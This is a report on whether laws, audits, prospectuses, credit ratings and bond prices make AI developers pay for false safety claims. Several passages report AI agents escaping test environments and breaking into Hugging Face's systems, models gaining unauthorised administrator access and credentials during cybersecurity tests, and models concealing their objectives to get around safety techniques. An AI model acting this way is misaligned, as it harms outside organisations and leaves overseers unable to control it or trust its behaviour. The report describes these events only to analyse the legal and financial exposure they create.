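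## Laws, audits and lawsuits that make a false safety claim costly

A broken safety promise is more likely to threaten repayment if it also breaks a law, because the developer can then lose money even if no accident occurs. Several US and European laws cover false statements about AI safety. Most carry small fines, and few require anyone to check what developers claim.

### Fraud against investors

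Rule 10b-5, the broadest US rule against lying to investors, bans "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling securities, including bonds. Courts have applied it to press releases as well as formal filings, so it could cover a safety claim on a developer's website. An investor who sues has to prove that the company made the false statement knowingly or recklessly and that the statement caused a loss.

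Vague claims are fairly safe under this rule, because courts usually dismiss a phrase such as "we take safety seriously" as salesmanship that no reasonable investor would rely on. Saying nothing is even safer, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that an omission breaks the rule only if it makes another statement misleading. A developer that lets outsiders test only half its models doesn't have to disclose that, but it can't announce that they test all of them.

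Investors have a stronger claim when a company sells its bonds to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, even if the falsehood was an honest mistake. Suppose a developer misdescribes its safety testing in that filing and sells $5 billion of bonds at 100 cents on the dollar. If the price falls to 94 when investors learn the truth, they could claim up to $300 million, less any part of the fall that the developer can prove had another cause. The banks that sold the bonds are liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care. After the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in 2002, investors recovered about $6.1 billion, most of it from banks that had underwritten its bonds.

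Private deals offer much less of this protection. An exemption called Rule 144A covers bonds sold only to large institutions, and the special-purpose vehicles that own data centres often borrow this way. In *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995), the Supreme Court limited prospectus liability to public offerings, so buyers in private deals generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Syndicated loans usually fall outside securities law. In *Kirschner v. JP Morgan Chase Bank* (2023), a federal appeals court held that the loan notes in dispute were not securities.

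Securities law protects banks less than bondholders, but banks may have a quicker remedy through their loan contracts. If the borrower has promised that everything it told the bank is accurate, a false safety report may put the borrower in default, and the bank can demand repayment without first proving fraud.

A bondholder's fraud claim against the company is worth almost nothing if the company fails, because US bankruptcy law ranks the claim below the bonds themselves. Bondholders must also show a loss. If nobody thinks safety affects repayment, bond prices won't fall when a false safety claim comes to light, and bondholders will have no loss to recover. Shareholders may still sue, because share prices react more strongly, and a large settlement would leave the company with less money to repay its debts.

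### The SEC's cases on AI claims

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring a case without showing that any investor lost money. Its best-known AI-washing cases are small. In March 2024 it charged two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $225,000 and $175,000. Presto Automation, which sold AI for taking drive-through orders, settled in January 2025 without a fine. Presto had said its product eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the SEC found that most orders still needed human help. In April 2025 the SEC accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers were completing them by hand.

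All these cases concern capability, and in each the SEC could compare the claim with a fairly simple fact, such as whether software or people did the work. Nobody can check "our model is safe" in that way. But if a developer claims that it monitors every test or has outsiders examine every model, the SEC could check that claim against the developer's own records. It would not need a new legal theory to pursue such a claim if investors had reason to consider it important.

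### Fines under state and European law

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares California, New York and Illinois laws on AI developers' safety disclosures. The laws apply mainly to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with every new model. The European Union's AI Act imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

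| Law | In force | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

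California's SB 53 bans "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A large developer also breaks the law if it publishes no framework or ignores the one it has. But catastrophic risk means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage, so the ban would not cover a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers. It also exempts false statements that the developer made reasonably and in good faith. Legislators added that exemption to the bill and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

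The laws let developers decide what to promise. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by testing more or by promising less, and promising less is cheaper. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could.

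Loose wording also makes a breach hard to prove. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released a coding model without following its own framework. SB 53 had made that framework binding the month before. OpenAI said it had complied. According to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation, members of the public can complain about such a case, but only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

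The fines are tiny beside a leading developer's income. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour:

**$3 million ÷ $13 billion ≈ 0.02% of a year's revenue, or about two hours**

California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 40 minutes of revenue for OpenAI, which has annual revenue of $13 billion. New York's maximum of $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue even for the smallest company these laws cover, which would have revenue of $500 million. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual revenue, or $390 million for OpenAI. A court could add up fines for several violations, but 130 of New York's largest fines would be needed to reach that amount.

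If a false safety claim lowers the spread on $10 billion of a developer's debt by 8 basis points, the developer saves $8 million a year. A $3 million fine every year would not make the claim unprofitable, even if the state were certain to discover it. A $390 million fine would make it unprofitable if the yearly chance of discovery were only a little above 2%.

EU law requires developers of the most powerful AI models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer that fails to do this or gives it misleading information when it asks for documents. An overstated safety claim in a blog post does not in itself breach these duties. Much of what the Commission receives is confidential, so a lender may learn of a problem only if the Commission announces a fine.

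Congress could override state AI laws, including SB 53, and two drafts in 2026 proposed to do so. A House draft would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also give AI companies a legal duty of care (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That duty could matter more to creditors than the disclosure laws it replaced, because a developer might have to pay for harm even when no false statement caused it.

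### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53, its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), possibly in part because legislators had narrowed some of the law's incident categories to events that actually cause harm. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

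On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two older and broader laws, against unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit comes close to describing a claim-work gap. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had told the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight". It had also described robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to contain its models. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

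Bonta also alleges that OpenAI disclosed too little. The company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, a lender who read everything OpenAI published would have known of at most about a third of the incidents.

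OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face hack and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The allegations have not yet been tested in court.

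California is seeking court orders to end the practices it objects to, repayment of money wrongly obtained, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum is $400,000 if each of 80 incidents is one violation, or $5 billion if each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement counts as one. A judge can set a lower amount per violation, but the total can still be large. In California's suit against Johnson & Johnson over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial court imposed $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations, and an appeals court upheld about $302 million of the total.

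Court orders may matter more to creditors than penalties. If a court made OpenAI suspend risky tests until it had better safeguards, new models could come out late. If a company with $13 billion in annual revenue lost a tenth of a year's sales, that would be $1.3 billion, more than 400 times the largest New York fine. But better safeguards might prevent a worse accident, so some lenders could welcome the order.

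At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to children and other users. Florida, which sued in June 2026, accuses the company and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. Damages grow with the harm done, unlike fines with a fixed maximum, so a lender has more reason to worry about many such suits than about one breach of a disclosure law.

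### Auditors by the end of December

California acted within four months of the incident, but it knew where to look because the agents had attacked another company. To find a false claim before an accident, someone has to inspect a developer's records routinely. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Each company will also set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety.

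Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord that includes this agreement as nonbinding. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses the date faces no penalty. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that two further deadlines, for control standards and board reviews, fall in January 2027. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors about a month before they are due to settle the minimum standards for internal controls. None of the announced deadlines is for publishing the auditors' findings.

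The companies choose their own auditors and presumably pay them, much as issuers pay the reviewers who certify green bonds. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested changes to a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI audits could adopt all three changes, though a judgement about safety culture would be harder to repeat than a pollution measurement.

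Illinois law will go further than the White House accord. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's framework requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Bondholders would have a regular public document to compare with the developer's claims. But the developer still picks the auditor, and the redactions could remove the details a lender most wants. A compliance audit also can't show whether the framework itself is any good.

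As of December 2026, a false safety claim is most likely to be discovered after an accident, a leak or a subpoena. The developer can then face legal penalties, sometimes heavy ones, but the government is unlikely to penalize an exaggeration that causes no visible trouble. If Congress does not preempt the Illinois law, the chance of discovery should rise starting in 2028, but the largest fine will still equal about two hours of OpenAI's revenue.

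### Whether any of this could move a spread

A bondholder could reasonably ignore most of these laws because enforcement is slow and the fines are far too small. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the appeals court ruled in 2022, when many loans from 2016 would have matured. In the earlier Merton example, even a fine worth a twentieth of the company's assets added only about 8 basis points to the credit spread. For a developer with $500 billion in assets, that fine would be $25 billion, more than 8,000 times New York's largest fine.

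This objection is convincing for fines, but a lawsuit can affect a developer long before a judgment if the developer must keep borrowing. The company must hand over internal records, some of which become public, and new lenders can read them before setting their rates. Holders of a 30-year bond can also expect a verdict before the bond matures.

Lenders may start charging more to borrowers who exaggerate even when the penalties are small. The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 action and China's five-year plan may both have worked mainly by drawing attention to exaggeration, and a lawsuit that compares a developer's safety assurances with its own count of failures might do the same.

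## What prospectuses and credit ratings say about safety

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks in a prospectus, and buyers can sue if the description is materially false. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October, contains such a description. Lenders can read it too, but the right to sue over it belongs to people who buy the shares. The reasons behind a credit rating indicate which facts matter to the people who judge whether a developer will repay.

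### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risks take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing. Anthropic states that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that some of its staff share this concern. Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. A model with the wrong goals could therefore damage that work or operate outside the controls Anthropic intended.

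Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warns that this may reduce its ability to measure alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It adds that a catastrophe could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover.

A more specific disclosure, reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), is that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. This disclosure is more useful to a lender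 than a general warning, because the affected organisations know what happened and could contradict a false account.

Anthropic also says its safety work might fall behind because its success depends on having the most capable models, whose abilities may grow faster than it can develop and check safety measures. But more safety testing could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Investors thus learn that the company could lose money by doing too little safety work or too much.

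### Candour and legal caution

These warnings also protect Anthropic in court. A shareholder who loses money after an accident has to show that the company misled investors, which is difficult if the prospectus described that kind of accident. Under the US courts' "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a specific warning can keep an optimistic forecast in the same document from being legally misleading. Congress created a similar protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on the courts' doctrine.

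The doctrine does not cover events that have already happened. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company for presenting security failures as a future risk when it allegedly already knew of one. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to disclose what its four models did, and a careless developer with equally good lawyers would probably have done the same.

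Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that all the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones print a warning about catastrophe. A lender who reads the warning should raise the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to only 53%.

The length of the warnings is not much of a guide to safety either. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing for its 2012 public offering. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, though few people expect its machines to threaten humanity. Much of the increase since 2012 is probably due to ordinary legal practice.

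Yet a warning can also hurt the company that makes it. Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. The victim of an accident could cite the prospectus as proof that Anthropic knew of the danger. Such proof would hurt a developer that had done little about the danger more than one that had taken precautions, so the warnings may be slightly better evidence of care than the example implies.

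Mills calls the filing's risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that to sound like a normal company, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both can be right, because the warnings are extreme by the standards of other companies but mild compared with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

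If Mowshowitz is right, any measure of the gap between Anthropic's safety claims and its safety work depends on which document the claims come from. A researcher who scored the prospectus would conclude that Anthropic promises less than if they had scored its safety policies, even though the safety work is the same.

None of the warnings above includes the amount Anthropic spends on safety. Such a figure would be valuable in a prospectus because the company would be liable if it were false, whereas OpenAI made its 20% computing pledge in an ordinary announcement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti writes that its disclosures so far describe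 effort rather than results.

According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron rather than a regulatory filing. OpenAI's costs of $34 billion were about 2.6 times its revenue, and close to half of that spending went to Microsoft. A lender can work out from these headline figures how fast the company was losing money, but not how much it spent on safety.

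### When keeping a safety promise raises credit risk

Genuine safety work can also make a developer a riskier borrower. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

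Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay or abandon purchases.

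According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic says its views on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for staff. The company still plans to continue its political advocacy. It also discloses a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls, though a company can face either for reasons unrelated to its safety positions.

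The refusal is a costly signal in Spence's sense. It is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than any published policy, because a developer that only wanted to look principled would probably have given in. But the cost includes lost government business, which also matters to lenders, so they may charge Anthropic a higher rate for keeping its promise even if they fully believe the promise.

This could mislead a researcher who compares developers. Suppose two developers promise the same limits on military use. One keeps its promise, and lenders charge it an extra 20 basis points for the risk of government retaliation. The other quietly drops its promise, and lenders who find out charge it an extra 8 basis points for dishonesty. The developer that dropped its promise pays 12 basis points less, so a simple comparison would suggest that lenders reward overstatement even though they punish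 it. The researcher would have to account separately for each developer's relations with the government. Greenwashing studies face this problem less often, since governments are more likely to penalise companies for polluting than for limiting pollution.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount its shares. Before the prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 but thought the filing could move that score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range of any factor in its scorecard.

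Bondholders, whose gains are capped, might view the same structure more favourably. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of the company's directors, and those directors may be less inclined to take big risks for growth. However, Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### The BB+ rating from June

Anthropic received its first known credit rating in June 2026, months before investors could read its prospectus. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller competitor of Moody's, S&P and Fitch, rated the company BB+, one step below investment grade, with a stable outlook. The rating stayed private until the *Financial Times* obtained the documents, according to *Anthropic信用评级曝光* by the financial journalist 许. That is probably why Semafor's *Liz's view* described Anthropic at the time as having no rating to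 rely on.

KBRA rated a $35 billion chip financing led by the investment firm Apollo. Broadcom, the chipmaker, guaranteed most of the debt. Only about $4.4 billion depended directly on Anthropic's credit, and investors in that part received a higher yield.

KBRA had little financial information about Anthropic. It received revenue and adjusted operating income, as annualised figures for the first quarter and company forecasts for the second, but not free cash flow or EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), two standard measures of a borrower's ability to pay. Anthropic was also considering issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares, to pay for chips leased from Broadcom. KBRA did not see the notes' detailed terms.

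Its analysts filled the gaps with assumptions and used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model. They received only one forecast, in which Anthropic predicted second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. Actual revenue was $11.5 billion.

The reported reasons for the rating do not include safety. KBRA may have considered it without saying so, but an agency that had to estimate the company's cash flow is unlikely to have inspected its safety tests. The public could not have learned anything from Anthropic's draft prospectus at that point either, because the company had submitted it confidentially, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June.

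KBRA's general research on loans for AI computing has a similar focus. Its key considerations include the durability of cash flow, contract terms, power costs, the competitiveness of the hardware, dependence on a few customers, and refinancing risk. The central question in KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* is whether customers will still pay an attractive price for the chips after the first contract ends. A serious accident could drive those customers away, so safety could affect cash flow, but KBRA does not list it as a consideration.

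### Lobbying for investment grade

Moody's, S&P and Fitch matter more to Anthropic's borrowing costs than KBRA does. In September 2026, bankers were lobbying the large agencies to rate Anthropic and OpenAI BBB-, the rating S&P gives Oracle. Oracle earned more than $20 billion in operating profit in its latest financial year, as 鲍 reports in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*, but it had $168 billion of debt, $260 billion of off-balance-sheet data-centre leases and negative free cash flow. S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB- in the summer because of these burdens.

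The AI developers had much weaker profits, but their private valuations were close to $1 trillion, which gave lenders some protection because shareholders absorb losses first. Anthropic has since reported two consecutive quarters of adjusted profit.

For months the investment firm Blackstone told its partners to expect an investment-grade rating for Anthropic by the end of the year. In late October, after guidance from the large rating agencies, it told investors in a new $63 billion chip financing that a rating in the BB range or above was more likely, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“黑色星期五”的导火索* (2026). By 23 November managers of large bond funds also expected a BB rating. They worried that Anthropic might not generate enough cash to meet its spending commitments, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026).

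Anthropic's commitments come to $900.9 billion through 2045. About $186.2 billion of that depends on conditions or on contracts that can end before performance, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026), which also shows when the payments fall due.

| Period | Commitments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months after September 2026 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
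| From then to the end of 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion a year at the same pace. That is slightly less than the commitments due in the first 12 months and little more than half the yearly average after that. Bond investors can reasonably doubt that the company will grow fast enough to meet these commitments, even if they believe everything it says about safety.

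Investment-grade ratings from at least two of the three large agencies could also end some guarantees and restrictions in Anthropic's existing credit line. As of 23 November, none of the three had published a rating, so their reasons are not yet public. S&P had commented on the June chip financing, but its concern was Broadcom. It considered the first part of the deal negative for Broadcom's credit, according to *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors* (Miller, 2026).

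SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has investment-grade ratings from all three agencies, according to the financial commentator Kevin Paffrath, quoted by 凤凰网. Paffrath suggests that the company's rocket launches and Starlink satellite service may explain the ratings. If so, the ratings reflect income that does not depend on AI, and lenders could not use them to judge xAI's safety work.

### How a safety failure could reach a rating

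Anthropic presents safety to investors mainly as a source of legal and commercial risk. None of the reported reasons for its actual and expected credit ratings involves safety or the company's conduct, such as how many of its models outsiders test before release. A rating agency would probably take an accident into account once it affected cash flow.

Anthropic says its customers can cut their usage quickly, while some of its supply contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. It also says that if it misses certain payments, it could default on other agreements, and then have to repay debt early and lose access to computing power.

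Anthropic could survive a short interruption in sales. If an accident stopped all sales for three months, it would lose about $16.8 billion of revenue at its third-quarter rate. In September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its public offering has since raised at least $81.3 billion more.

A lasting loss of trust would be more dangerous. Suppose an accident cut revenue permanently to half its third-quarter rate, or $33.6 billion a year, while the commitments stayed as planned:

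**first year's shortfall = 70.7 − 33.6 = $37.1 billion**

**each later year's shortfall ≈ 117 − 33.6 = about $84 billion**

Starting with $228 billion, Anthropic would run out of money early in the fourth year. The example ignores salaries and other costs, which would bring that date forward, and new borrowing and cancelled contracts, which would delay it. A two-year loan might still be repaid in full, but a lender considering a ten-year loan has good reason to ask how likely such an accident is.

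A rating agency might also give safety more weight when a borrower is close to the investment-grade cutoff, where Hussain and colleagues found a larger greenwashing effect. KBRA rates Anthropic one step below the cutoff, so a small change in an analyst's view of its safety work could determine whether it reaches investment grade. The same change would matter much less for Alphabet, which is rated far above the cutoff.

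## The prices of AI developers' debt

Before June 2026, bond investors had no direct way to bet on Anthropic, because the company had never sold a corporate bond. Two very large chip financings have since put a price on its credit, although Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. Investors can also bet indirectly on OpenAI through Oracle, which supplies it with computing power, and on xAI through its owner, SpaceX. Several of these borrowers had to pay more to borrow as the year went on. The analysts and reporters cited below mostly blamed the large volume of new debt and weak cash flow, and none named overstated safety claims as a cause.

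### The June financing for Anthropic

The June deal pays for chips that Google develops with Broadcom's help. The borrower is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic and repays its lenders from the rent. The vehicle raised its money in four layers, according to Communications Today's *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*.

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's backing |
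|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes, for banks | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 notes, for insurers and other institutions | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity from a unit of Apollo, which owns the vehicle | $0.8 billion | None | No |

These amounts add up to $35.3 billion, which fits the reported total of about $35 billion. The financial journalist 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单* gives $600 million for the A1 notes, which would make the total only $29.9 billion. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* also gives about $6 billion, so the $600 million figure is probably a mistake by a factor of ten.

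The A1 and A2 notes are senior, so their holders have first claim on the vehicle's money. If Anthropic stops paying rent for long enough, the vehicle sells the chips. If the sale raises less than the senior holders are owed, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if they were owed $30 billion and the chips sold for $22 billion, Broadcom would pay $8 billion and the holders of the junior B notes would get nothing. Broadcom's risk shrinks as the vehicle repays the notes over five years.

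Apollo's announcement (2026) described the deal's size and purpose but left out the guarantee. Campbell and Pau, who reported the omission, consider the arrangement riskier for Broadcom than similar deals are for Nvidia, which has more money to fall back on.

### What the 275 basis points pay for

The junior notes pay 8.5% and the A2 notes 5.75%, a difference of 275 basis points, or about $124 million a year on $4.5 billion. The difference in yield is probably wider. Communications Today and Quartz (2026) report that investors bought the junior notes at face value, but 张 and The Paypers report a price of 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. That discount adds roughly 25 to 50 basis points to the yearly yield on a five-year note that repays its principal at the end, and more if the vehicle repays the notes gradually.

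Much of the difference arises because the junior debt has no guarantee, so its holders rely on Anthropic's credit, while senior holders rely mainly on Broadcom's. Meta gave a similar guarantee for its Louisiana data centre, and those bonds traded in line with Meta's own debt. The 5.75% is therefore closer to the rate lenders would charge Broadcom than to the rate they would charge a safer Anthropic.

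Junior holders are also repaid only after $30 billion of other debt when the vehicle sells the chips. If the vehicle still owes the full amount and the chips fetch $32 billion, junior holders recover $2 billion of their $4.5 billion, and at $30 billion or less they recover nothing. They may also want an illiquidity premium, because such an unusual private note could be hard to sell. 张 reports that some bidders had not seen Anthropic's financial figures before it filed for its public offering. Those bidders may have charged for uncertainty about ordinary matters such as revenue.

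A comparison with other risky bonds gives an idea of how much these features cost. 张 puts the yield on both senior layers at about 5.75%, which implies a government benchmark of about 4.75% and a junior spread of about 375 basis points. 鲍 reports in *IPO后又天量发债“惹毛”市场，SpaceX债券直逼“垃圾级”* that the average spread on BB-rated bonds later that month was 167 basis points. Anthropic had a BB+ rating, so the junior spread was more than twice what investors charged a typical company with a similar rating. Low rank, illiquidity and unfamiliarity could easily explain the difference.

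Lenders might also have charged something for doubts about Anthropic's safety work, but the price is not enough to determine how much, because lenders with different estimates of default risk could pay the same price for the same note. Suppose a default would wipe out the junior notes, and ignore the small expected loss on the senior ones. A lender that puts the chance of default at 1% a year is charging 100 of the 275 basis points for expected losses and 175 for other premiums. At 2%, it is charging 200 for expected losses and 75 for other premiums. A lender that puts the chance at 1.1%, but would have put it at 1% if it trusted Anthropic's safety claims, is charging 10 basis points for distrust.

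To isolate that charge, a researcher would need a second vehicle with the same chips, ranking and guarantee, leased to a developer with equally good finances and safety work but more modest claims.

### Why guaranteed lenders need not study the developer

Senior lenders lose money only if Anthropic stops paying, the chips sell for too little to cover the senior debt, and Broadcom fails to keep its promise. Suppose the yearly chance that Anthropic stops paying is 2%, the chips would then sell for $15 billion against $30 billion of senior debt, and Broadcom would pay nothing in 1% of such cases. Now suppose the true chance that Anthropic stops paying is 4%, but an overstated safety claim hides this.

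| Who bears the loss | Expected yearly loss at 2% | Expected yearly loss at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Senior lenders | $3 million | $6 million |
| Junior lenders | $90 million | $180 million |
| Broadcom | $297 million | $594 million |

The hidden risk costs senior lenders 1 basis point and junior lenders 200. A senior lender would do better to study Broadcom's accounts, which showed $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash in May, than Anthropic's safety work. Broadcom has the most reason to investigate that work, but it doesn't charge an interest rate that outsiders can observe. If Broadcom wants compensation for the risk, it may charge more for the chips.

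Broadcom also has a reason to overlook the risk, because the guarantee helps it sell chips. In March its chief executive, Hock Tan, was cautious about giving such guarantees, according to someone who had spoken with Broadcom's executives. 张 reports that Tan changed his position while Nvidia was using similar financing to sell its chips.

The assumption that Broadcom would almost always pay may be too optimistic. If a serious AI accident led governments to restrict advanced models, Anthropic's income, the value of used AI chips and Broadcom's own sales could fall together. The guarantee would then be weakest when the lenders needed it. Senior lenders who worry about this have some reason to study the whole industry's safety, but still little reason to check one developer's claims.

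### The October financing

By August, Broadcom was discussing more than $60 billion of further debt to buy chips for Anthropic and others (Dina, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*, 2026). The early plan was for $42 billion of senior debt supported by Broadcom and $18 billion of unsupported junior debt, half of which would come from Blackstone (EconoTimes, *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating*, 2026). The companies announced $63 billion of debt on 26 October. About $43.5 billion of that is senior, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, which leaves about $19.5 billion of junior debt.

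The deal nearly failed. In 董, in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资*, the account drawn from American press reports is that some banks considered withdrawing because interest rates and the risks of the AI market had risen. Tan negotiated with bank executives over the last weekend, agreed to pay higher rates and offered them stronger protection against losses. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must now cover this shortfall:

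**Broadcom pays = 72.5% of the rent still owed − proceeds from selling the equipment**

If Anthropic still owes $60 billion and the equipment sells for $25 billion, Broadcom pays $18.5 billion ($43.5 billion − $25 billion). If the equipment sells for more than $43.5 billion, Broadcom pays nothing.

The junior debt reportedly yields more than 10%, at least 150 basis points above the interest on June's junior notes. This figure is less certain than the others because it comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026), which relies on a social media post published in mid-October, before the parties settled the final terms.

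Several safety incidents became public between the two deals, but general interest rates also rose, the new deal was almost twice as large, and lenders already held a lot of AI debt. Any of these could have contributed to the increase. 董 reports that companies around the world had raised more than $455 billion for AI that year. Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a data centre in Kansas City even after roughly doubling the yield. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Apollo had not yet passed on all of the June debt to other investors, though Apollo said it had.

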